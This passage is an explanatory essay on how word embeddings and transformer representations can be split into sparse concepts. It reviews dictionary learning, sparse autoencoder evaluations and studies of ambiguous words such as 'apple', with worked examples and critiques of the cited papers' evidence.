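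In their model, a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female. Each attribute independently affects which words occur together. How often two words co-occur, relative to chance, is therefore a product with one factor per attribute. The logarithm of this product, the PMI, is a sum with one term per attribute.

For example, suppose that agreement on royalty adds 1 to the PMI and disagreement subtracts 1, while gender adds or subtracts 0.5. These are the values for the neighbour "duchess", who is royal and female:

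| Word | Royalty | Gender | PMI with "duchess" |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| queen | +1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| woman | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

"King" and "man" differ by 2, and so do "queen" and "woman". The two differences also match for every other neighbour, because only royalty separates the words in each pair. Vectors that reproduce these values must therefore satisfy king − man = queen − woman. Without the logarithm, the differences would be 1.65 − 0.22 = 1.43 and 4.48 − 0.61 = 3.87.

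Korchinski and colleagues prove that each word vector in this model is a constant vector plus one contribution for each attribute, positive if the word has the attribute and negative if it doesn't. This is close to the sums that Zhang and colleagues compute. If we add the negative contribution of every attribute to the constant, each word vector becomes a shared vector plus a positive amount for each attribute the word has.

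They compared the model with co-occurrence counts for 10,000 words from Wikipedia, using a standard set of 19,544 analogies. As the model predicts, vectors built from the logarithms solved more analogies than vectors built from the raw ratios. Deleting the direct co-occurrences between the words in the relevant pairs, such as "king" with "queen", hardly reduced accuracy, because the pattern also appears in each word's co-occurrences with thousands of others. In a simulation with 12 attributes, analogies still worked very well after the researchers added noise and removed 85 per cent of the possible words.

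The paper lists ambiguity, such as that of "bank", among its limitations. Every word in the model has one answer per attribute, but "apple" is edible in some uses and not in others. For such a word, the co-occurrence frequencies of the senses are averaged before the logarithm is taken, which gives a different result from averaging the logarithms. In the example with "pie", the two values were 3.4 and 1.4. The attribute model therefore explains sums of concepts within one sense, and Theorem 2 explains sums of senses, but combining them gives only an approximate formula for the concept weights of an ambiguous word.

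Independence is another strong assumption. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) extends the analysis to properties that vary continuously, and assumes that the hidden properties driving co-occurrence are weakly correlated. But "fruit" and "organism" are strongly related, since every fruit comes from an organism.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) studies such relations using WordNet's tree of categories. It finds that words close together in the tree co-occur more than expected, and that this excess falls rapidly towards zero with distance. It then derives how the vectors of a regular branch should be arranged from the average pattern, ignoring how individual words deviate from it. The vectors capture finer distinctions as dimensions are added. If "apple" inherits part of its position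 from a branch of living things, its weights on "fruit" and "organism" partly reflect the same contexts, so a different dictionary could reasonably combine the two concepts into one.

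## How far can the concepts and weights be trusted?

Nobody can look up the true concepts in the embedding of "apple", so the evidence for a decomposition is indirect. Researchers can check whether a concept vector behaves as its name suggests and whether the same concepts appear in another run. They can also check directly whether a method finds the right concepts by testing it on artificial data whose concepts they chose in advance.

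### Moving a word by adding a concept

If the vector that people named "female" stands for being female, adding it to "king" should lead to "queen". Zhang and colleagues tried calculations of this kind, each time with 4 times a concept vector, and looked up the word nearest to the result:

| Calculation | Nearest word |
|---|---|
| good + 4 "superlative" | best |
| king + 4 "female" | queen |
| Italy + 4 "national" | Italian |
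| hospital + 4 "vehicle" | ambulance |
| unwise + 4 "negative prefix" | prudent |
| soldier − 4 "military" | man |
| dancers − 4 "profession" | dance |
| kindle − 4 "book" | ipad |

Most of these results fit the names well. A Kindle is an e-reader, and without the books it is a tablet much like an iPad. The exception is "unwise", which already has a negative prefix. One would expect subtracting the concept, rather than adding it, to give "prudent", so the plus sign may be a misprint.

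The examples are weaker evidence than they look, because there are only eight and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often such calculations fail. The results also depend heavily on the starting word. If "king" has the average length of 7.2 and "female" is at right angles to it, their sum still has a cosine of 0.87 with "king". "Queen" can therefore come first only if it is even closer to the sum or if the search excludes "king". If "king" is excluded, the answer will probably be one of its close neighbours whatever one adds, and "queen" is an obvious candidate. A stricter test would add random vectors of length 4 to the same starting words and count how often the expected word still comes first.

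The "female" vector may also contain more than its name suggests. The words closest to it include "dowager", "bedchamber", "courtier" and "lordly", which have at least as much to do with royal courts as with women. A vector that mixed "female" with some "royal" would still turn "king" into "queen", so turning "waiter" into "waitress" would be a better test of whether the name is accurate.

### Analogies

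In an analogy task, the goal is to find a missing word, such as the word that relates to "policeman" as "wife" relates to "husband". The usual method calculates wife − husband + policeman and takes the nearest word, which here is "policemen", a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues add a filter based on their groups of related concepts. The answer must have a higher weight on the relevant group, here "female", than the task's words from the opposite category, here the male words. "Policemen" should fail this condition, so "policewoman" could be chosen instead.

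They tested the filter on the standard set of 14 analogy tasks, using GloVe, fastText and two versions of word2vec. The two versions are skip-gram, which learns to predict a word's neighbours, and CBOW, which learns to predict a word from its neighbours.

| Embeddings | Correct without the filter | Correct with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 72.69% | 77.96% |
| word2vec (skip-gram) | 72.70% | 76.63% |
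| word2vec (CBOW) | 72.56% | 75.59% |
| fastText | 74.42% | 75.86% |

For GloVe, the filter removes about a fifth of the errors. It helps more with grammar, where accuracy rises from 72.59 to 79.80 per cent, than with meaning, where it rises from 72.84 to 75.31. The filter makes the results worse in three cases (two tasks with GloVe and one with skip-gram), and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because their clustering failed to group the right concepts together.

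However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the filter uses more information. The usual method uses only three words, while the filter also requires somebody to specify which concepts matter for the task and which words belong to the opposite category. With a list of male and female words, one could average the differences between known pairs and use that direction to reject "policemen", without any dictionary of concepts. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 5-point gain comes from the concepts and how much from knowing the category. The concepts must contribute something, since a filter based on unrelated concepts would reject many correct answers.

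A category filter also can't correct a wrong answer that belongs to the right category. In one question, the usual method answers "shanghai" instead of "china". A filter for countries can correct this, but it couldn't if the wrong answer were "japan". This may be why the filter helps fastText so little on questions about meaning, raising its accuracy only from 40.81 to 41.42 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also used learned concepts to create three new analogy tasks. One of them, based on a "profession" concept, pairs "entertain" with "entertainer" and "poem" with "poet". With the filter, GloVe's accuracy on the new tasks rises from 59.56 to 67.21 per cent. That gain is partly circular, since the questions and the filter came from the same dictionary. The 59.56 per cent is more interesting because it comes from ordinary vector arithmetic, which shows that the relations found with the dictionary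 do exist in the embeddings.

### Picking a word's senses out of a lineup

Arora and colleagues tested whether their atoms of discourse match the word senses that dictionaries list. They took 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses from WordNet, and students described each sense with eight related words. For the animal sense of "bat", these include "nocturnal", "wing" and "cave". In the test, which they call a police lineup, a program gets a word and 20 of these descriptions, and must pick out the ones that belong to the word from decoys that belong to other words.

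The program finds up to five atoms for the word and for each of its inflected forms, such as "bats". It scores every description by its similarity to an atom and to the word's own vector, subtracting the average similarity so that descriptions made of popular words don't score too high. For each atom, the program keeps the two descriptions with the highest scores, and it returns the top four of those it kept. Of the descriptions it returned, 65 per cent were correct (the precision), and it found 75 per cent of the true senses (the recall). Picking four at random would give a precision of about 18 per cent and a recall of 20 per cent. Arora and colleagues also gave the test to people and report that the program did about as well as non-native speakers of English.

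This is good evidence that the vectors contain several senses of a word and that a program can extract them. It is less clear how much the atoms contribute. Arora and colleagues included the similarity to the word's own vector because 2,000 atoms are too coarse to represent all the senses in WordNet. A description of one of the word's common senses could score well on that similarity alone. They don't report a result for the word vector without the atoms, which would show how much the atoms add. The test also measures only whether a sense is present, so it doesn't support any particular weight.

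### Other runs and other texts

Running dictionary learning again from a different random start could produce different concepts. When Arora and colleagues repeated their runs, a large share of the atoms turned up again, though the paper gives no percentage. Zhang and colleagues report finding similar kinds of concepts in GloVe, fastText and word2vec. The concepts are therefore unlikely to be just a product of one starting point or one embedding method.

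Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the concepts are correct. If a method is biased toward merging "fruit" with "dessert", it will probably merge them in every run.

The training text clearly affects which concepts a word has. "King" has a "bedding" concept in GloVe vectors trained on Common Crawl but not in those trained on Wikipedia. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues counted how often "king" occurs in Wikipedia near the 100 strongest words for "royal" and near those for "bedding". The average count for "royal" was more than 30 times higher.

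A word's vector may contain a meaning even when the matching concept is missing from the decomposition. The penalty of 0.5 can push a rare sense into the remainder, and the bed-size sense of "king" may be rare enough in Wikipedia for this to happen. With a lower penalty, "bedding" might appear in both versions of "king".

A word's weights depend on the embedding method and the corpus as well as on what the word means. In fastText, "sing" has an unusually high weight on "present tense", a concept for words ending in "-ing". FastText builds a word's vector partly from short strings of letters, and "sing" contains "ing". "Apple" would presumably have different weights in vectors trained on cookbooks.

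### A small remainder with the wrong concepts

Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders much more severely than they have tested dictionaries for word embeddings. One of the main questions is whether a small remainder shows that an autoencoder has found the right concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They created 3,200 concept vectors in random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder on these sums, giving each the correct dictionary size and average number of concepts per data point.

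The four designs differ mainly in how they keep the weights sparse:

- TopK keeps exactly the 20 highest weights for every vector.
- BatchTopK keeps the highest weights across a whole batch, so some vectors get more than 20 and others fewer.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each concept and drops weights below it.
- Matryoshka trains nested parts of the dictionary, so the first few concept vectors have to work without the rest.

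In the simplest setting, where all concepts were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka reproduced about 67 per cent of the variation in the data or slightly more, which many researchers would consider reasonable. But they found almost none of the concepts. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true concept vectors had a cosine above 0.8 with any learned vector. TopK found 99.9 per cent of the concepts. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

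In a more realistic setting, where some concepts were much more common than others, all four designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation. TopK found 43 per cent of the concepts and the others between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. Rare concepts are easy to miss because a concept that appears in one vector out of 100,000 hardly affects the average remainder.

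The failures don't prove that these designs are always bad. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger artificial test, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. Some of the concepts are correlated, and many form a hierarchy in which, for example, "dog" can appear only with "animal". None of the designs they trained recovered everything, but Matryoshka came closest to the true concepts, despite its poor reconstruction. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own versions of four designs on the same benchmark, TopK had the highest recovery score and Matryoshka the lowest. The ranking evidently depends on the training settings and how recovery is measured. In both studies, the length of the remainder was a poor guide to the quality of the concepts.

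### Comparing learned concepts with random ones

Real language models come with no list of true concepts to check against, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose training they restricted. In one version, the concept vectors are random and never change. In another, they can change, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, the encoder is random, so training can change which input patterns activate each concept only by adjusting a threshold. If the usual tests measure whether an autoencoder has learned meaningful concepts, all three restricted versions should do badly.

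These are results for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active concepts per vector:

| Autoencoder | Variation reproduced | Predicting a property from one concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Concept vectors near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random concept vectors | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

(Guessing would score 0.50 in the second column. The last column measures whether changing the weights can, for example, move Paris to Japan in the model's answers without also changing the language that Parisians speak.)

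Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe each concept and then predict which texts would activate it. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one whose vectors stayed near their random starting values. A convincing description of a concept therefore doesn't prove that training found the right vector.

The paper's summary says that the handicapped versions "match" the trained ones, which is too strong. Across all the models and layers tested, the trained versions were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at prediction from one concept in 21, and at editing in 20. Each version was run only three times, so the comparisons may have missed some real differences.

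The restriction to a cosine of 0.8 also still allows the autoencoder in the second row of the table to learn a good deal. A vector of length 1 that keeps 0.8 of its starting direction can have a component of 0.6 in a new direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It could thus reach a cosine of 0.6 with a true concept, whereas two random vectors in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully random vectors are a cleaner comparison, and they reproduce much less of the variation.

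The tests may be too imprecise to detect better concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a popular set of tests five times on the same autoencoder. One test measures how well a single concept predicts a property, and he calculated that scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.035 before the difference means much. The gap between the trained and random concept vectors in the table is only 0.03. A newer version of this test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, can detect differences of 0.004. Two other scores in the set, which Korznikov and colleagues didn't use, can get worse as training continues. So when random vectors do nearly as well as trained ones, the concepts may be poor, the test may be poor, or both. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

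### Too few concepts per vector

Too much sparsity can produce the wrong concepts, even though sparsity was supposed to select the right sum among many. For example, suppose there are two concepts at right angles, "fruit" = (1, 0) and "dessert" = (0, 1), and ten words. Four words are pure fruit, (1, 0), four are both, (1, 1), and two are pure dessert, (0, 1). Suppose also that each word may use only one concept.

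With the true dictionary, each of the four mixed words must leave out one of its concepts, which leaves a remainder with a squared length of 1, for a total of 4. If a blend of the two concepts, (0.71, 0.71), replaces "dessert", the mixed words fit perfectly. Only the two dessert words then have a remainder, with a squared length of 0.5 each, so the total falls to 1. A program that minimises the remainder will therefore select the blend over the true concept. If each word may use two concepts with non-negative weights, the true dictionary leaves no remainder, so the blend no longer has an advantage.

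In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) demonstrate the effect in 100 dimensions with 50 artificial concepts, 11 of which are active on average. With a limit of 11, an autoencoder learned the true concepts. With a limit of 5, it learned blends, but its average squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. Researchers who compare designs by their error at a given sparsity, as is common, would therefore reject the true dictionary.

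In a smaller experiment with five concepts, the autoencoder started from the correct answer, but with the limit set slightly too low, at 1.8 concepts per vector instead of 2. Training moved it away from that answer. If one concept tended to occur with the others, the other four concept vectors each took on a little of it, and if it tended to be absent when the others were present, they took on a negative amount of it. By the same logic, a "fruit" vector might include a small negative amount of "parliament" because texts about fruit seldom mention parliaments.

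Allowing too many concepts also caused blends, but many of the learned concepts remained correct. The autoencoder still found the true concepts when the limit started too high and was gradually lowered to the right value. Starting too low and raising the limit left some errors in place. So if the right limit is unknown, it seems safer to start too high than too low.

Blended concept vectors tend to overlap because several contain the same ingredients. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this overlap to look for the right limit on the number of concepts per vector. They average the absolute value of the cosine between every pair of concept vectors. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true number of concepts. In two small language models, it rose sharply when the limit fell below about 200, and prediction from a few concepts was also best near that limit. Many public autoencoders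 use fewer than 100. The curve for one of the models was nearly flat over a wide range, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the measure to rule out limits that are clearly too low, not to find an exact value.

### What carries over to word embeddings?

Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data is harder to decompose than word embeddings in one respect, because it has 32 concepts per dimension, whereas Zhang and colleagues' dictionary has about 3 and Arora and colleagues' about 7. By the rough rule from compressed sensing, finding the weights of 20 active concepts out of 3,200 takes about 101 dimensions, and the data has only 100. For "apple" the same rule gave about 42 dimensions, well below GloVe's 300. Recovery should therefore be easier for word embeddings, if a dictionary of 1,000 vectors is large enough. If language involves 20,000 concepts, some of those vectors must each stand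 for several.

Some problems with autoencoders come from encoders that calculate all the weights in one pass. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an encoder generally shrinks or loses overlapping concepts unless very few are active. FISTA avoids this problem, although Zhang and colleagues' penalty causes some shrinkage of its own.

Dictionaries learned from word embeddings probably neglect rare concepts too. Zhang and colleagues' dictionary favours frequent words, so a concept found only in uncommon words has little influence on it. Arora and colleagues count all words equally, which helps with concepts whose words are rare, but not with concepts that appear in only a handful of words. For "apple", the common concepts "fruit" and "mobile&IT" are more reliable than a specialised one, such as apple varieties, would be.

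Blending is the most serious worry for word embeddings. If each sense needs three or four atoms, a word with three unrelated senses could need around ten, twice the five that Arora and colleagues allow. But the mistakes among a word's last atoms suggest that five is already too many for other words. *SynthSAEBench* found a related problem in autoencoders that use matching pursuit. They shortened the remainder by using chance overlaps between concept vectors, without learning the true concepts.

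Zhang and colleagues let the number of concepts vary from word to word, but their penalty can also favor blends. In the two-dimensional example, a word at (1, 1) needs a total weight of 2 with the true concepts and only 1.41 with the blend. With a penalty of 0.5 per unit of weight, the blend lowers the total penalty by 0.29. If enough words combine fruit with dessert, this reduction could outweigh the poorer fit for words that involve only one of them. The concept called "fruit" in the "apple" line might therefore contain some dessert. Its nearest words include "custard" and "pudding", which could mean that it is a blend, or that it is an accurate fruit concept and fruit is often mentioned with puddings.

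Neither group compared its dictionary with a random one, but a rough calculation suggests that the learned vectors would do well against one. If a million words were spread evenly over 300 dimensions, the word closest to a random vector would have a cosine of just under 0.3 with it. For the twelve concept vectors that Zhang and colleagues list, the closest words have cosines between 0.56 and 0.80. Real word vectors aren't spread evenly, so random vectors would probably score somewhat above 0.3. In Yamagiwa and colleagues' comparison, the PCA axes of the same kind of embeddings had no clear meaning, so it seems that people can't find a theme in just any direction. This evidence supports the view that the learned vectors follow real patterns in the vocabulary, though such a pattern could be a blend of two concepts that often occur together.

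### Checks worth running

A dictionary of 1,000 concepts for word embeddings takes only a few hours to learn, so most of the missing checks are cheap.

One check is to learn the dictionary at least three times from different starting points and match up the concept vectors. Arora and colleagues observe that two topics look similar to people when their vectors have a dot product above 0.85, and quite different when it is below 0.5. Someone who wants to rely on the "dessert" concept in "apple" could require every run to have a matching concept, with a dot product above 0.85 and a similar weight in "apple". One run isn't enough for choosing between similar methods either. In his audit, Chanin trained four variants of an autoencoder from three starting points each, and on several tests a different variant scored best for each starting point.

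The sparsity penalty needs the same treatment. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.3 to 1, and one could learn a separate dictionary at several values in that range and below it. Changing the penalty while keeping the old dictionary would not be enough, because any blended concepts would remain. If "fruit" and "dessert" are separate at 0.3 and merge at 0.5, then 0.5 is probably too high. The average overlap between concept vectors can also indicate that the penalty is too high, especially if the overlap jumps at some value.

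To build a random baseline, one can draw 1,000 random vectors with the same overall spread as the word embeddings, keep them fixed, and calculate weights with the same penalty. Korznikov and colleagues recommend comparing the learned dictionary with the baseline separately on every measure used to defend it. For word embeddings, the comparison should include the names given to concepts. People could read lists of top words from both dictionaries, without knowing which dictionary each list came from, and say whether they see a common theme.

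Interventions, such as adding "female" to "king", need larger samples and controls. One could add "female" to 100 male words, compare the results with those of adding random vectors of the same length, and record what else changed. If "waiter" turns into "duchess", the "female" vector contains more than gender. Repeating the decomposition with embeddings from a different corpus would also help separate a word's meaning from patterns specific to web text.

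All of these checks could miss a blend of concepts that appears in every run and behaves sensibly. The merged words in the previous section had known answers, but they tested whether senses add up, not whether a program finds the right concepts. A more direct test would use artificial embeddings that resemble the real ones, with 300 dimensions, a thousand or more known concepts, realistic correlations and about nine active concepts per word. Running Zhang and colleagues' method on these would show how many of the known concepts it recovers, how accurate the weights are, and which kinds of concept it tends to merge.

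## What happens to the mixture when the word stands in a sentence?

BERT and nearly all current language models are transformers. Each time "apple" occurs in a text, a transformer changes the word's starting vector in a series of steps called layers. BERT's standard version has 12 layers, and some larger models have 80. The vector after any layer is a contextual embedding.

Each layer adds a change to the vector and keeps what was there before:

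new vector = old vector + change

Part of the change comes from attention, which brings in information from other words. It multiplies their vectors by a table of numbers and adds up the results, giving more influence to words that the model treats as relevant. The rest comes from a small neural network that processes each position separately. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) stress that the attention table is the same for every text. It therefore always turns a concept's direction in "peeled" into the same direction at "apple", and only the size depends on the sentence.

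With invented numbers and the toy concepts from the beginning, two layers might do this:

| | "She peeled the apple" | "She sold her shares in apple" |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 4 technology + 3 fruit | 4 technology + 3 fruit |
| First change | −2 technology + 1 fruit | +1 technology − 1 fruit |
| Second change | −1.5 technology + 0.5 fruit | +0.5 technology − 1.5 fruit |
| Result | 0.5 technology + 4.5 fruit | 5.5 technology + 0.5 fruit |

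A layer can remove a concept only by adding a vector that points the opposite way, and this vector may not cancel the concept exactly.

BERT can use the words on both sides of "apple", while GPT-2 and most models that generate text can use only the words before it.

### One dictionary for all layers of BERT

Since each layer's output is the starting vector plus all the changes so far, Yun and colleagues learned a single dictionary for the vectors from every layer of BERT. This let them follow a concept's weight through the whole model. They used a method similar to Zhang and colleagues' for word embeddings, with a penalty of 0.27 per unit of weight, but reduced the influence of frequent words on the dictionary so that "the" would not count for more than a rare word. Training took about two days on one graphics card.

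Learned concept 30 responds to the word "left". At layer 0, the five occurrences with the highest weights include a man who left his family, a left hand and the left wing of a party. At layer 2, most of the top occurrences mean leaving, though one refers to what was left of a tropical depression. At layer 4, all five mean leaving.

To measure this, Yun and colleagues used the Brown corpus, in which people have labelled every word's part of speech. At layer 0, the average weight on concept 30 was the same whether "left" was a verb or not. By layer 4 the two groups hardly overlapped. A simple classifier that used only this weight could then tell whether "left" was a verb:

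| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on concept 30 at layer 4 | 97.2% | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech | 97.5% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| An older tagger (averaged perceptron) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 94.1% |

A single number does impressively well here, but a lead of 0.2 points on one word doesn't show that it is the better method. The two taggers' task was also harder, since they label every word in a text, while the classifier only made a yes-or-no choice about "left".

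The test also measures grammar more than meaning. The strongest examples of concept 30 at layer 4 include a man who left everything to his son, another who left a story unfinished, and a government that left thousands unemployed. All of them use "left" as a verb, but not all match the concept's label, "leaving, exiting". The concept for "light" is even more mixed. Its label describes the noun for what makes things visible, but its top examples at layer 4 include a light-brown car, a light-industrial building and pirates portrayed in a sympathetic light. So layer 4 separates the verb "left" from the adjective very well, but it doesn't sort every word into its dictionary senses.

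Some concepts cover more than one spelling. The top examples of a "plants" concept mention trees, grass and green plants. A similarly broad "fruit" concept would be more useful for "apple" than one that covers only that spelling.

Yun and colleagues also found that word-level concepts usually peak in the early layers and then fade slowly, while the later layers add concepts about the sentence. One of these later concepts responds to measurements converted in parentheses, such as inches followed by centimetres. None of its 200 strongest examples fit this pattern at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5 per cent did at layer 8 and 95.5 per cent at layer 10. The vector for "apple" in a late layer may therefore have lost most of its "mobile&IT" weight and gained several concepts unrelated to apples.

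### Do the senses keep moving apart?

One might expect two senses to be furthest apart at the end of the model. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, found that they are furthest apart in the middle. They compared the vectors of a word in two sentences with different meanings, such as a grizzly "bear" and a woman who couldn't "bear" her grief. The table gives typical cosine distances (1 minus the cosine) for words with unrelated meanings:

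| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Meanwhile, the model's predictions for the next word grew more different with each layer. When Scott and colleagues moved a word's late-layer vector from one sentence into the other, about 95 per cent of the ten most likely next words matched those predicted for the sentence the vector came from.

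The swaps show that a small angle between two vectors can have a large effect on the prediction, so a late vector may still distinguish the senses when its cosine suggests otherwise. The swaps are weaker evidence about meaning, because near the end of the model the prediction at a position depends almost entirely on the vector there. Changing that vector will change the prediction, whatever the vector represents.

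The distances also reflect more than the word's sense. One of the example sentences begins "The bank of the river", and all three models use only earlier words, so the only context for "bank" was "The". Scott and colleagues checked the effect of word order by comparing "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" with "cat" in "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers the distance was 0.22, well below the 0.55 for different meanings. But these two sentences contain the same words, so a better comparison would use two unrelated sentences in which "bank" has the same meaning.

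### The spelling stays

A decomposition can show more directly whether the two senses use different concepts. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025), using 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different meanings in the other half. For each pair, they checked whether the word's strongest concept in a sparse autoencoder was the same in both sentences.

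For "space", the strongest concept in a sentence about astronauts made GPT-2 small more likely to produce words like "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". In a sentence about a gap between teeth, a different concept was strongest, and it made "occupied" and "vacated" more likely. From about the sixth of the model's 12 layers, different meanings increasingly had different strongest concepts. However, Minegishi and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with random activations gets the best possible score for separating meanings this way, because it hardly ever picks the same concept twice. The score is informative only if sentences with the same meaning also tend to share a concept.

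In one sentence where "ball" means a dance, its strongest concept favoured "oons", "istics" and "park". The more natural explanation is that each completes a longer word (balloons, ballistics, ballpark), though Minegishi and colleagues connect "park" with social gatherings. The strongest concept seems to concern the word's letters, even though the sentence makes its meaning clear.

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how common this is. They compared pairs of sentences that used the same word or different words, with the same meaning or different meanings. For each pair, they calculated how similar the model's neuron activity was. (A neuron here is one entry in a list of numbers that a layer computes to produce its change.) They used 407 ambiguous words from SemCor and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

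In all nine, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activity than different words with the same meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa express the difference as

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − neither the same)

If sharing a word adds an amount F to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds M, then R = (F − M)/(F + M). An R of 1 means that only the word matters, and an R of 0 means that word and meaning matter equally. In GPT-2, R falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share of F + M falls from about 87 to 65 per cent. In BERT, R falls to 0.21, a share of about 60 per cent, and it doesn't reach zero in any of the models. These figures probably understate the role of meaning, because the same-meaning pairs rely on WordNet synonyms, few of which mean exactly the same thing.

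### How many concepts blend senses?

Ait Hou and Hwa also report that 18 to 36 per cent of the sparse autoencoder features active for an ambiguous word "blend senses". In the eighth layer of GPT-2, for example, an ambiguous word had on average 18.6 active features, of which 2.7 responded about equally to both meanings. A dictionary four times as large gave similar percentages, so the cause isn't simply a lack of features.

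"Blend" is also a stronger word than the test supports. A concept counts as blind to a word's senses if it is active for both meanings and its average activations for them differ by less than half of their typical spread. An accurate "singular noun" concept would meet this condition for "apple", because the fruit and the company are both singular nouns. The paper's main example is a concept that is blind to the senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it represents word form. But it is active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs, so it responds to too many different spellings to identify any of them.

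The percentages are rough because each meaning had only about ten sentences. The difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.45, nearly as large as the cut-off of 0.5, so many concepts could land on the wrong side of the cut-off by chance.

Fewer than 1 per cent of single neurons in the 12-layer models differed strongly between two senses, but this does not necessarily mean that very little of the model deals with meaning. In a separate test on 20 ambiguous nouns, a classifier that used only the "blind" neurons of GPT-2 identified the sense 83.6 per cent of the time, compared with 88.3 per cent for all neurons. Many small differences can evidently add up to a clear one, which a sparse sum could miss because a penalty on weight removes small contributions first.

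### One "Apple" or two?

Saurez and colleagues tested "Apple" in Llama 3 8B. They wrote 50 descriptions for each of four fruits (apple, grape, orange and banana) and four companies (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon). The descriptions avoid the name, as in "The fruit associated with Newton's discovery of gravity". They then ran each name through the model and used the resulting vector as the direction for its class. They assigned each description to the class whose direction had the highest dot product with the description's vector.

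Saurez and colleagues combined the fruits and the companies in two ways. 69 per cent of the descriptions went to the right class with a single "Apple" for both meanings, and 65.7 per cent did with "Fruit apple" and "Company Apple" as separate classes. Because these results are similar, they conclude that both meanings exist together in the "Apple" vector, and that context changes their sizes without selecting one.

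The comparison doesn't support this conclusion. Combining the two meanings of "Apple" into one class leaves seven classes instead of eight, and a description of the fruit counts as correct even if the model's vectors can't distinguish it from the company. This makes the task easier, so the score should be somewhat higher whether or not the meanings are superposed.

The overall accuracy also doesn't show whether descriptions of both the company and the fruit were matched to "Apple". Of the 400 descriptions, 50 (12.5 per cent) are of the fruit. If "Apple" represented only the company and all 50 were misclassified, the accuracy could still be as high as 87.5 per cent. The separate test with four fruits has the same problem. A method could get every apple wrong and still reach 75 per cent, and the three methods that Saurez and colleagues tried on this model scored between 59 and 74. Separate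 results for the two kinds of "Apple" description would show whether the vector contains both meanings.

Even a good result there would say little about what context does, because the word "apple" never appears in the descriptions. Their theory doesn't settle the matter either. It writes a contextual vector as

h = α d + η

where d is the fixed direction of a concept, α is its size in this context, and η is everything else. The equation allows α to be small, and it equally allows α to be zero, in which case context has selected one meaning after all.

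One could test this directly by finding a fruit direction from words like "pear" and "grape" and a company direction from "Google" and "Microsoft", then measuring both in every occurrence of "apple" in a set of sentences, at every layer. The labelled "apple" sentences on Hugging Face would suit this well. If the company component in sentences about fruit fell to the level found for "pear", context would have removed the company meaning. If it stayed clearly above that level, the claim of Saurez and colleagues would be right.

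### What a sentence leaves open

Some meanings stay mixed because the text doesn't contain enough information to separate them, not because the model fails. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, show this with invented words. They replaced pairs of words in recipes and children's stories with single invented words, then trained small GPT-2 models on the altered texts. "Structalade" stood for both "structure" and "marmelade" (their spelling), and "papango" for both papaya and mango. The models' internal vectors separated the two meanings of words like "structalade", but those for words like "papango" stayed general. A recipe usually makes clear whether something is a structure or a jam, but many sentences about a papaya would also fit a mango.

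"Apple" involves both kinds of uncertainty. A few words are usually enough to tell the fruit from the company, and the results for "left" and "space" suggest that the concepts for the two senses then separate within the first half of the model. The variety can't be determined from a sentence about two apples in a pie, so there is no reason to expect the vector to favour one. Spelling and grammar are the same in both senses, so their concepts should keep similar weights in a recipe and in a stock market report.

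The position of the word matters too. If a text begins with "Apple", GPT-2's vector for it at each layer is the same whether the next word is "pie" or "shares". The vectors of the later words can reflect the right meaning, but the one for "Apple" remains a mixture.

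## What can the remainder of a word embedding hold?

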